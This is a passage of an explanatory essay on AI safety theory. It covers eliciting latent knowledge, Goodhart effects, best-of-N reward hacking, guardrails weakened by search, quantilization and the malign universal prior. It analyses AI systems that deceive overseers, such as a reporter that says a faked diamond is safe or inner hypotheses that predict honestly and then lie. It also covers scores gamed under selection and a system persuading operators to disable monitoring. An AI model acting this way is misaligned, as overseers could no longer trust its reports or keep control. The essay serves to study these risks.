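The Predictor can also evaluate statements about the exact posterior it approximates, such as "The posterior probability that the minister is lying is below 0.3". The prior and the dataset determine whether this statement is true, even though nobody can observe the minister's intentions. The Predictor might estimate the probability of a lie at 0.4, and assign a probability of 0.2 to the exact posterior being below 0.3. The second estimate indicates how uncertain the first is, but both come from the same network and may share errors.

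The notation has no variable for the estimate $Q(y\mid x)$ before its release, or for the computation behind it. Suppose the system works for ten hours on whether a painting is a forgery and releases an answer of 0.9. If a later query treats this release as an intervention, the number can't change the probability that the painting is a forgery, because an intervention could have set it to anything. If the query treats the release as an observation, the number would be good evidence for a predictor with only a second to compute. But the formal model doesn't represent the careful calculation that produced the number, so the Predictor would have to learn from records how reliable such answers are, as it would for any other source.

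Computing an answer can also affect the world. If traders see that the system took ten hours over a question about a bank, they may conclude that the bank is in trouble. Users can ask about the computer using ordinary statements, but the guardrail's comparison misses this effect because the ten hours have passed whether or not the system releases its answer.

### What acting adds

None of the three difficulties depends on acting. The size problem arises for any finite system built to model a world that contains it. Naturalized induction arises for any system that forecasts its own inputs, and the people who write the records for a third-person predictor face a version of it. The computers in the red rooms have to work out which copy they are even if they only predict.

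Acting adds stakes to the anthropic problem, and these can determine which probability to use. Suppose every computer whose camera shows red can buy a ticket that pays $1 if all the rooms are red. A hundred computers buy tickets if all the rooms are red, and ten do if they aren't, so the group breaks even on average at 10/11 of a dollar per ticket, or about 91 cents. If only one of the computers that see red may buy a ticket, the break-even price is 50 cents. These prices correspond to the two probabilities that all the rooms are red, 10/11 and 1/2. A predictor has no bets of its own to determine which probability to use, so the people who use its answer have to specify which situation they are in.

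## How can people trust answers that they cannot check?

Someone who asks a predictor the right question still has to decide whether to believe the answer. If the question was hard enough to need a predictor, they usually can't work out the answer themselves. This is the problem of robust delegation, which Demski and Garrabrant say applies even to an agent that is "just trying to make a powerful tool".

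MIRI's *Robust Delegation* gives two reasons why delegation is hard. People may be unable to state exactly what they want, and delegation is only worthwhile if the delegate can do things they can't. The first reason applies to the people who word a predictor's questions and write its safety rules, and the second applies fully to the predictor itself.

### Relying on a method instead of its results

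Vingean reflection means trusting a reasoner to pursue one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. MIRI compares it to planning a route through an unfamiliar city without planning each step. Standard decision theory can't describe this trust because it assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs. If such a reasoner knew that its successor would follow one particular optimal policy, it would already know what the successor would do. People who use a predictor also have to trust it without knowing its answers in advance, since they wouldn't need it if they could predict them.

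They might try to trust the method that produces the answers. Suppose a mathematician who reasons in standard arithmetic builds a machine that announces a statement only after proving it in the same arithmetic. To rely on the machine without checking its proofs, the mathematician needs to know, for every statement P, that if arithmetic proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem, a system that can prove this about P can also prove P. A system that could prove it about every statement could therefore prove false statements, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. Stronger axioms would let the mathematician trust this machine, but trusting a machine that used those axioms would require even stronger ones.

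Agents that trust their successors without any justification have a different problem, the procrastination paradox. They can put off a task forever because they always expect a later self to do it. A laboratory could similarly keep leaving the audit of its predictor to the next version because it expects that version to be better at auditing.

People usually trust a tool because of its track record, and Löb's theorem does not prevent this. If 3,000 randomly chosen answers contain no mistakes, then with 95% confidence the error rate on questions of that kind is below 0.1%. But nobody can tell whether a sample contains mistakes if the answers cannot be checked.

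A track record doesn't automatically carry over to the next version either. The Scientist AI Predictor has no goals to pass on, so the tiling problem doesn't arise for it. But its developers still have to decide whether to trust each new version they train on a larger dataset. The extra data should improve its answers overall, but some may get worse.

The new records may also contain the old version's mistakes. Suppose the first version tells 500 doctors that a certain rash is an allergy when it is an infection, and they all write "allergy" in their notes. Unless the second version takes into account that the doctors consulted the same predictor, it will count one mistake as 500 pieces of evidence. The design's causal models can represent this influence, but developers would have to record who used the first version and for what.

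### Switching the predictor off

People can correct such mistakes only if they are able to replace the predictor. Corrigibility, or accepting changes of this kind, is hard to achieve in an agent with a goal, because the agent will probably achieve less of that goal if someone switches it off. A predictor that doesn't select its answers for their effects has no such reason to resist. (Whether training could give it a hidden goal is a separate question.)

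A predictor's answers can still make people less willing to switch it off. Suppose a hospital asks how many patients would suffer if it stopped using the predictor for a week so that engineers could inspect it. The correct answer might be 12, and that answer might lead the managers to cancel the inspection. The predictor would give the same answer about any other machine the hospital depended on as much.

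Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a possible harm for the guardrail to prevent. One of their examples is a system that reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for instance by persuading operators to disable monitoring. Under that definition, the guardrail might withhold the answer of 12, and the managers would lack a fact they need to decide responsibly. The designers therefore have to say whether an accurate forecast that discourages an inspection counts as harm.

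### Who defines harm?

Value learning is the problem of getting a system to learn the goals of someone less intelligent and less consistent than itself. MIRI compares it to helping a toddler achieve the toddler's goals. The toddler may be too irrational to have stable goals, may want things that make no sense, and may seem to want almost anything, depending on how the helper words the questions.

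A predictor can forecast the weather without learning anyone's goals, but the guardrail can't work until someone has defined the harmful event $H$. Bengio and colleagues call this a "very difficult normative question" and do not try to answer it. They say a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think $H$ doesn't have to be that robust because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. Bengio said in his 2025 talk that society should choose the red lines, democratically if possible.

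The Predictor itself is of only limited help with moral questions. If a philosopher writes that torture is wrong, the dataset records that the philosopher wrote it. Bengio and his co-authors claim accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false, and do not promise that the system will converge on the moral truth. The Predictor could forecast which actions a particular panel would condemn, but someone would have to choose the panel and word the question.

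Designers can write $H$ in ordinary language, and the Predictor can divide its probability between readings of it. Suppose that releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% on one reading and leaves it at 0.1% on another. If the Predictor gives the first reading a probability of 0.3, its overall estimate rises to 0.37%, and a guardrail that blocks any doubling of the odds withholds the answer. If it gives the first reading only 0.05, the estimate rises to 0.145% and the guardrail releases the answer. An unusual reading therefore offers protection only if the Predictor gives it enough probability.

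A guardrail can miss harm if its designers define harm by something that people can count. One of the paper's examples is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Its designers might define $H$ as clinics diagnosing a severe illness in more than 100 users. But advice that kept ill users away from clinics would also reduce the number of diagnoses, so the guardrail would allow it. Defining $H$ as more than 100 users becoming severely ill, whether or not anyone diagnoses them, fixes this problem. The guardrail then depends on the Predictor's answers about facts that people may never record.

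### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why answers that people cannot check are hard to trust. They imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with more sensors and machinery than its owner can operate, so an AI system operates it. The system contains a predictor that uses camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos look good.

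Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera. The predicted video would still show a diamond on its pedestal, and the owner would approve.

The predictor is correct that the camera will show a diamond. But to predict this after someone has tampered with the camera, it must somehow take the tampering into account. The predictor therefore already contains the information the owner needs. Getting a system to report such information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

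Developers could train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculation and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Nobody can supply reliable answers for the hardest cases, so developers would have to train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weaker AI system operates the vault and people can tell what happened from the video and the actions.

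Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator works out where the diamond is from the predictor's calculation and reports that. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions and reports that. Both are right in every easy case. When the pedestal holds a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

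Mistakes in the training data favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and the same trick fools them into mislabelling 20. The human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while a direct translator that is always right matches only 980.

Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method once they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. They consider having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who doesn't think of number 9 will see nothing wrong, but the operator can label the case correctly. Training on the operator's labels penalises a reporter that simulates this observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses.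 The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a neural network may produce knowledge with fewer resources than any process that also explains it to people. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that takes only slightly more resources than training the system without one, so they can't assume that human understanding would keep up.

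### What correct feedback leaves open

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally prove part of this argument. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's model of the world. In their setting, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess.

They prove that, with such feedback, every system that performs as well as possible will simulate the evaluator if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system could learn to predict. They also prove that training may produce a simulator even if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training. This second result holds for any training method that has no preference between systems that perform equally well.

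Their example is a system that learns to recognise faulty computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the system could match them by learning either to find faults or to predict which faults the engineer would find. The two methods give different answers only when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The second theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also does not rule out training methods that favor some systems over others, for instance because they are simpler or because of what researchers find inside them. Any real training method probably favors some systems, though not necessarily honest ones. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. Ward also co-authored the 2026 paper on that design.

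*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality. The model learns to give the answers that suit each level of oversight, and users then ask for the answer that would suit an ideal evaluator. The paper cites research from 2022 in which language models could often estimate whether their own answers were correct, and researchers found truth-related patterns in models' internal activity without using labels. These findings suggest that a model often has relevant knowledge before it reliably reports it. But if no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, the method depends on the model generalising correctly from the best evaluator available.

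### When the words do not fit the model

A direct translator needs to match the words of a question to the concepts in the predictor's model, which is called ontology identification. In a simple case from Christiano and colleagues, people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor represents what is at each position in space. The translator can search the positions until it finds the diamond, then choose the description that fits.

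That works only if the predictor's model contains something that corresponds to a diamond. Christiano and colleagues consider imitative generalisation, in which people adopt whatever changes to their own view of the world would most improve their predictions. In the worst case, the best model has no place for familiar concepts such as diamonds and robbers, so people who adopted that model could no longer use it to answer questions about those things. Friedl and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that the system and its developers use the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would be if the question referred to nothing in the system's model.

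Three of the survey's world-model problems apply here: high-level models, multi-level models and ontological crises. Suppose a predictor could model every cell in a hospital patient, and someone asks whether the patient is alive. For most of history, the heart and the brain stopped at nearly the same time, so "alive" did not need to distinguish between them. A ventilator can now keep the heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working. The cell model gives the state of both organs but does not determine which one "alive" refers to. People have to settle that by convention or law, and a guardrail whose definition of harm includes death depends on what they decide.

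### The Scientist AI's partial answer

In the SmartVault, nobody knows in advance what the predictor's internal concepts are. The Scientist AI design instead names each latent variable in ordinary language. If its dataset covered the vault, a guard's note that the diamond was safe would be a communication act, like the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is flat. "The diamond was on the pedestal at noon" would be a separate variable with its own probability.

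This reduces the damage from human mistakes. The Predictor can fit the record of a mistaken note without treating the note as true, so wrong labels no longer give the human simulator its 20-case advantage.

The design does not remove the ambiguity when no record distinguishes the diamond from a perfect fake. Suppose two causal models fit every record equally well. In model A, whether "The diamond was on the pedestal" is true depends on what the thieves did. In model B, it depends on what a person watching the footage would conclude. The data can't favour either model, so the posterior odds are the same as the prior odds:

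$$\frac{P(A\mid D_n)}{P(B\mid D_n)}=\frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)}\approx 2^{\,\ell(B)-\ell(A)}.$$

The last step assumes a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its length $\ell$. If B takes 20 more bits to describe than A, the odds in favour of A are about a million to one.

Bengio and colleagues expect the ordinary meaning to have such an advantage, because a variable with a different hidden meaning would need a longer description and would fit the related evidence less well. That is plausible for words that appear in many measurements and claims. However, the Predictor already needs a detailed model of human beliefs to predict what people write. Model B can reuse that model, while model A may need a complicated rule to pick out diamonds from the underlying physics. If B were 20 bits shorter, the odds would be about a million to one in its favour.

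The 2026 paper recommends testing whether the system keeps the two meanings apart, for example with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim. It also suggests checking that answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. In his talk, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meanings of latent variables might drift, and proposed comparing them with the meanings an ordinary language model gives to the same words. A human simulator could pass this comparison, because it also uses words as people do.

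Questions that were once open but have since been settled would make a better test. Friedl and colleagues use the discovery of Neptune to show how a hidden fact can become observable. In September 1846, Johann Galle first saw the planet about one degree from the position astronomers had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Developers could train a Predictor only on records from before that sighting and ask for the planet's position. An answer closer to the truth than the astronomers' own would show that the system was not just repeating their beliefs. The test would still leave out questions that people have never settled.

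Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that they have not fully solved ELK. The network may contain information that it can't express as statements, and the Explainer would never reveal that information. They argue that their safety guarantees don't need a full solution, because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare.

Bengio's talk adds a second argument. If the system sorts statements into true, false and unknown, the worst it can do, given enough data and computing power, is to answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer, so its confident answers are reliable. The argument covers statements that follow from the data, including statements about probabilities, but it assumes that the system has learned the intended meaning of those statements. If model B dominates, the Predictor will confidently report that the diamond is safe.

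Withheld knowledge can also lead to harm. Bengio recommends not acting when the system is unsure whether an action would cause harm. But the guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the probability of harm with and without releasing an answer. If the Predictor gives 0.5 in both cases because it lacks the relevant knowledge, the difference is zero and the guardrail releases the answer. The paper separately advises abstaining when uncertainty is large, so the scaffold would need an explicit rule for abstaining.

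### Agreement with the user

People who can't check an answer against the facts may judge it by their own opinion instead. Current language models tend to agree with users too readily, which is known as sycophancy. Bengio and colleagues warn that this can harm psychologically vulnerable people by confirming dangerous beliefs, and they criticise training methods that reward a model for pleasing its evaluators. Their design has no such reward, but customers could recreate the same pressure by choosing the predictor that agrees with them most.

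Relying on a predictor can also improve its track record without making the predictor any better, as happened in the earlier experiment with one or two boxes.

Suppose an inspector reviews the vault's footage from 1,000 nights and believes the diamond was safe on all of them, but on ten nights a thief had replaced it with a convincing fake. The human simulator's answers match the inspector's on all 1,000 nights, and the direct translator's match on 990. If the inspector kept the system that matched more often, they would keep the one that reported none of the ten thefts, and they would probably feel more confident afterwards.

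The ten disagreements are the most useful answers either system gives, but only if someone investigates them. A third system that missed all ten thefts and raised false alarms on ten ordinary nights would also agree with the inspector 990 times. The inspector would need a jeweller to examine the stone to tell this system apart from the direct translator.

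## What goes wrong when people choose plans by their predicted results?

Forecasts that are accurate enough one at a time become less reliable when someone picks out the most favourable one. Suppose a city asks a predictor how well each of 1,000 transport plans would work, and adopts the plan with the best forecast. If $M(a)$ is the forecast for plan $a$, the city adopts

$$a^*=\arg\max_a M(a).$$

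The city picks the plan with the best predicted result, a step the predictor doesn't perform itself. Together they form an optimiser, as the chess classifier did when combined with the rule for playing its top-rated move, and the goal comes entirely from the city.

Goodhart's law therefore applies to the pair. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The regularity here is that plans with better forecasts usually turn out better. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways it can break down: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. According to Demski and Garrabrant, regressional effects appear even under weak selection, while adversarial effects tend to need the strongest selection, so avoiding one form is no evidence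 of safety from the others.

### The best of 1,000 forecasts

Regressional Goodhart happens because choosing the plan with the highest forecast favours plans whose forecasts are too high. Suppose each plan's true value $G$ and forecast error $E$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the forecast $M=G+E$ has a variance of 2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average, so the highest forecast among 1,000 plans averages about $\sqrt2\times3.24\approx4.6$. Value and error contribute equally to the forecasts, so the chosen plan's true value averages only about 2.3.

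The city still does much better than it would with a random plan, which is worth 0 on average, though the best plan is worth about 3.2. But it expects 4.6, even though the forecasts are unbiased in the sense that plans truly worth 2 have an average forecast of 2. The city sees only the forecasts, and plans with a forecast of 2 are worth only 1 on average.

The disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that when all the options are equally good, the chosen option's forecast is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and by about two with 30.

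A Bayesian estimate removes the disappointment by taking the size of the errors into account:

$$\mathbb E(G\mid M)=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_E^2}\,M.$$

Here $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of the values and the errors. Both are 1, so the correction halves every forecast, turning 4.6 into 2.3, and the same plan still has the highest forecast.

The correction does change which plan the city chooses when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for 500 familiar plans and 3 for 500 unfamiliar ones. The highest raw forecast, about 9.6, almost certainly belongs to an unfamiliar plan worth about 1. The correction multiplies forecasts for familiar plans by 0.8 and those for unfamiliar plans by 0.1, so the city instead chooses a familiar plan worth about 2.7.

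An ideal Bayesian predictor would already have made this correction, and if its prior were right, choosing the plan with the best predicted result would cause no disappointment on average. Demski and Garrabrant say this is hard to achieve because the exact estimate often takes too much computation and can be trusted only if the true world is among the hypotheses. In the Scientist AI design, the trained Predictor would differ from the exact posterior, and selection would favour plans that these errors make look better than they are.

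If the city uses a wrong prior, its correction may remove only part of the overestimate. For example, if it assumes the errors have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2, the best forecast is about 7.2. The city corrects this to 3.6, but the plan is worth only 1.4. Testing forecasts on random plans would eventually reveal the mistake, but most of the tested plans would be ones that nobody would choose. In the original example, only about two plans in 1,000 have forecasts above 4.

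A second forecast of the winning plan, with errors independent of the first forecast's, would average 2.3 and so correct the city's expectations. Running the same network again would mostly repeat the first error.

Other kinds of error can do more harm than normal errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if large errors are common enough compared with large true values, then among the plans with the very highest forecasts, those with higher forecasts can be worse. For a simple version, suppose a spreadsheet mistake gives each plan in the example a 1 in 1,000 chance of a forecast of exactly 20, whatever the plan is worth. The chosen plan is then worth about 1.1 on average if the city compares 10 plans, 1.6 if it compares 100, and 0.8 if it compares 1,000. With 10,000 plans, the city almost certainly picks a plan with a mistaken forecast, and the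 average falls to nearly zero.

### Too much fertiliser

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads outside the range where the forecasts were tested. For example, suppose that $x$ kilograms of fertiliser per hectare give a wheat yield, in tonnes, of

$$2+0.04x-0.0001x^2.$$

If all the records come from farms that used between 0 and 50 kilograms, a straight line fits them to within 0.05 tonnes. A scaffold that uses the line to choose an amount up to 400 kilograms will choose 400, because the forecast is highest there, at about 16 tonnes. The true yield is 2 tonnes, the same as with no fertiliser. Testing the line on the recorded farms would not have revealed the problem.

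Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency and distinguish it from a regime change, in which the relationship itself differs in the new region. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

A predictor with a good prior would consider curved responses and be unsure about the result at 400 kilograms. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is enough, because a strong search produces proposals that score well under that particular prior. They add that a person's judgement couldn't be trusted under such conditions either. A user who compares three plans rarely has this problem, but a scaffold that generates millions of them may.

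### Crowded valleys and clever bidders

In causal Goodhart, acting on a measure breaks its connection to the goal. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Asking about interventions rather than observations avoids that mistake, as with the interest rate cut, but the intervention in the question also has to be the one people will carry out.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that building many windmills in an area can change the wind that justified building them. Suppose a single wind farm in a valley would produce 100 units of power a year, each additional farm there would cut every farm's output by 4, and a farm elsewhere would produce 80. Twenty companies separately ask a predictor what one farm in the valley would produce, and each gets the correct answer, 100. If they all build there, each farm produces 24, less than it would have produced elsewhere. The companies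 needed a forecast of what would happen if everyone who got the same forecast acted on it.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people who know how the user chooses plans. Suppose a ministry awards each contract to the bid with the lowest forecast cost overrun. Bidders can study which proposals get low forecasts and write theirs to match, without lying. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the other party only has to make its own gains coincide with the errors in the measure. By choosing the lowest forecast, the ministry then favours bids whose forecasts are too optimistic.

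The predictor could account for this if its data included bidders who knew the rule. Data from before the ministry used forecasts would not show it.

### Evidence from best-of-N sampling

Most experiments on this kind of selection use language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a question, and a checker or a reward model, which is trained to score answers, is used to select one. The score takes the place of the forecast. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is an early study of what happens when selection on such a score goes too far. The paper says its models were probably unable to manipulate the score deliberately, and it warns against extrapolating its results to systems that could.

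*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect of an unreliable checker on answer selection. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics problems. A single answer was right 21% of the time. With a perfect checker, the selected answer was right 77% of the time, because 77% of the problems had at least one right answer among the 32. Reversing 10% of the checker's verdicts reduced this to 53%, and reversing 30% reduced it to 29%. A checker that used only the format of the answers achieved 21%, the same as without selection.

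More samples don't repair such a checker. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify*, derives an exact formula for a system that submits a random answer from those its checker accepts. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right, $\tau$ the probability that the checker accepts a right answer, and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. As the number of answers grows, the success rate rises towards

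$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+f(1-p)}$$

and goes no higher. If the model answers a hard problem correctly 5% of the time and the checker is wrong 10% of the time, the limit is 32%. In data from an older model with 8 billion parameters, taking the most common answer gave a success rate of about 43% on competition mathematics, although at least one sampled answer was right for 98% of the problems.

These checkers limit the benefit of selection, but they don't make more selection harmful. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when it does become harmful. A system that submits the top-scoring answer succeeds only if the highest score among the right answers beats the highest score among the wrong ones. If both kinds of score are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ for correct and wrong answers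 and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, success rises at first and then falls when $\mu_c>\mu_w$ but $\sigma_w>\sigma_c$. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

samples. With a difference of 1 between the means and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, $n^\star$ is about 7. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it is about 3,000. A small change in how widely the wrong answers' scores vary can therefore decide whether selection is safe at the scale someone uses. Yano and colleagues report that scores from real reward models were consistent with the predicted patterns. They also propose estimating $n^\star$ from the scores alone, so that a system can stop sampling in time, but this requires assuming that the cluster with the higher average contains the right answers.

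*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes cases in which quality falls first and then rises, or falls from the start. Using several reward models reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it, according to research reviewed in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

Researchers can check the answers to mathematics problems, so they can measure where selection starts to make results worse. A city choosing among 1,000 plans can't measure this, because it carries out only one and never learns what the others would have done.

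### Guardrails under selection

A guardrail's result is also a kind of score, with only two values, pass and fail. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a scaffold that proposes a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The deployment layer then compares these estimates with thresholds to decide whether to allow the patch.

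Suppose there are a million possible patches, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the guardrail misses 1% of the harmful ones and passes all the harmless ones. If the scaffold proposes a patch at random, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is harmful and passes. Now suppose the scaffold instead takes the fastest-installing patch that passes, and the harmful patches all install faster than the rest because they skip a slow safety step. The guardrail removes 9,900 of the harmful patches, but the scaffold always chooses one of the 100 that remain. A guardrail that missed only 0.1% would still leave ten harmful patches at the top of the list, and the scaffold would choose one of those.

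Real harms won't correlate so closely with a scaffold's search criteria. But a guardrail's miss rate on random outputs doesn't measure its miss rate on outputs selected by a search, so developers need to test the guardrail together with the search it will be used with.

The number of attempts before a proposal passes a check is also evidence about whether it is safe. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026) shows that among mathematics answers that pass an imperfect check only after many attempts, the expected share of wrong answers rises with the number of attempts. The same reasoning applies to harmful proposals. For example, suppose that half of all tasks have no safe solution, and that for the other half, each proposal has an even chance of being safe. If a guardrail misses 1% of harmful proposals, about 3% of those that pass on the first attempt are harmful, compared with 91% of those that pass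 only on the tenth. A scaffold can therefore count rejections and hand the task to a person after a few.

A second guardrail would catch all but one of the 100 missed patches if its mistakes were independent of the first's, but they may not be. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

Selection also matters for the Scientist AI's safety argument, which relies on the claim that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues expect training to produce such errors only rarely, but a search outside the model can bring together errors that training did not coordinate. The scaffold collects the 100 missed patches even if they have nothing in common except that the guardrail misses them.

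### Choosing less hard

Quantilization reduces the damage by limiting how strongly people select plans by their forecasts. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of options that people trust, such as plans that human planners might propose. It keeps the fraction $f$ with the best forecasts and picks one at random.

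Discarding the rest multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by $1/f$. If the forecasts for trusted plans are too high by at most $c$ on average, counting only overestimates, the forecast for the selected plan is therefore too high by at most

$$\frac{c}{f}$$

on average. In the spreadsheet example, the mistakes alone add 20 to one forecast in 1,000, so $c=0.02$. Choosing from the top 1% limits their effect to 2. If exactly one of 1,000 plans has such a mistake, the city picks that plan one time in ten, and its choice is worth about 1.7 on average. Always taking the best forecast would select the mistake every time, and the chosen plan would be worth 0 on average.

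When there are no such mistakes, this protection leaves the city with a worse plan on average, because a random plan from the top 1% is worth about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the top plan. Taylor proved that, among rules that raise no plan's probability by a larger factor, quantilization chooses plans with the best forecasts on average.

Whether quantilization is the right rule depends on what the forecasts leave out. *When to use quantilization* explains that it works best when plans may be much worse than they look but not much better. If the hidden losses are small, people may as well choose the plan with the best predicted results. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, people can limit the losses only by sampling at random from the trusted distribution, without favoring plans that have better predicted results.

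The protection also weakens over a series of decisions, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Choosing from the top 1% three times can make a particular sequence of three plans a million times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, so a sequence that human planners would almost never follow can become a real possibility.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering $f$ may seem to improve results until a sudden failure. They also ask where the trusted distribution and the value of $c$ would come from. Past human plans are the obvious source, but they are a good one only if planners wrote them without the predictor. Once planners revise their drafts using its forecasts, new plans already reflect some of the selection that the quantilizer was supposed to limit, and an old estimate of $c$ may be too low.

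## Can a hypothesis inside the model be an agent with its own aims?

The bidders in the last section won contracts by learning how the ministry used its forecasts. Hypotheses in a Bayesian predictor also compete for weight, which they gain by being short and fitting the data. If a hypothesis described a world whose inhabitants understood this competition, they could try to win it and then use the predictor's answers for their own ends.

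Demski and Garrabrant list the problem of preventing this, called benign induction, under subsystem alignment, but they don't develop it. Most of the discussion concerns an argument Paul Christiano published in 2016 about the universal prior (Solomonoff's prior over all programs). *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restates the argument and answers several objections.

### Forecasters inside a short program

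*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how people could use such a predictor to get a person's conclusion without waiting for it. They would give the predictor the data from a sensor and ask for the next bits, which the person will produce after thinking for a year in a sealed room.

The intended hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and reads off this person's bits. Christiano argues that programs of another kind could outweigh it:

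1. A short program can describe a world in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of these beings work out that their world is a short program and that someone may be reading part of it as predictions.
3. They make that part match our sensor's data until a query that matters to them, and then give the answer that suits them.
4. Their program is shorter than the intended one, even counting the bits needed to match our sensor.

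Nobody has to add these beings to the predictor, because a sum over all programs already includes them.

For the first premise, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading one cell would take about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, objects that life would have to evolve fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment may take many bits. Xu answers that some enormous numbers have short descriptions. In any case, the premise depends on unbounded computation. Under the universal prior, a program's weight depends on its length but not its running time, so simulating billions of years of evolution doesn't lower it.

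### Can the inhabitants find their readers?

The second premise is harder to defend, because the inhabitants can't see what their program outputs. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* makes this objection using a simple machine with 80 separate output instructions, each of which writes a 0, writes a 1 or does nothing. Even inhabitants who knew every law of their world would face $3^{80}$ (about $10^{38}$) equally likely possibilities for these instructions, and intelligence wouldn't help them guess.

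Christiano replies in the same discussion that they needn't rely on one guess about the output rule. They can ignore rules they can't influence and send their message through many others at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or running experiments at unprecedented energies. Most of these attempts fail, but the intended hypothesis has a similar difficulty, because very few output rules read the bits of one particular camera, which its makers didn't design to be easy for a program to find.

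The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) also objects, in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. One reply to that post is that understanding a calculation well enough to influence it often takes much less computing power than running it. The objection also applies to us, since nobody in a computable world could use the exact prior. If people used an approximation, beings with bigger computers might be able to simulate them.

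### Why would they wait?

A program that predicts correctly and then switches to lying seems longer than one that just predicts correctly. Xu replies that the switch follows from what the inhabitants want, so it doesn't have to be written into the program. A treaty violation can likewise follow from the laws of physics without appearing in them.

Beings in different simple worlds may want different things, so their influence might cancel out. But a hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, so one simple world could dominate. Beings in a hundred equally simple worlds could also take turns, with those in each world acting with probability 1/100. This would reduce each world's influence only as much as adding about 7 bits to its length. The critic doubts that rational beings would gamble like this on an output channel they can't observe.

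The bound on a predictor's loss limits how often such a switch can succeed. Suppose the intended hypothesis is 1,000 bits long and predicts every observation with certainty. The predictor's total loss is then at most 1,000 bits. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the true outcome a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. This limit is reassuring if the errors fall on random queries, but less so if someone chooses the queries. The bound also doesn't cover answers about actions that nobody takes.

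Wyeth adds that the hostile hypothesis loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. However, he quotes Wei Dai's reply that the inhabitants could keep starting new simulations from our latest history.

### Counting the bits

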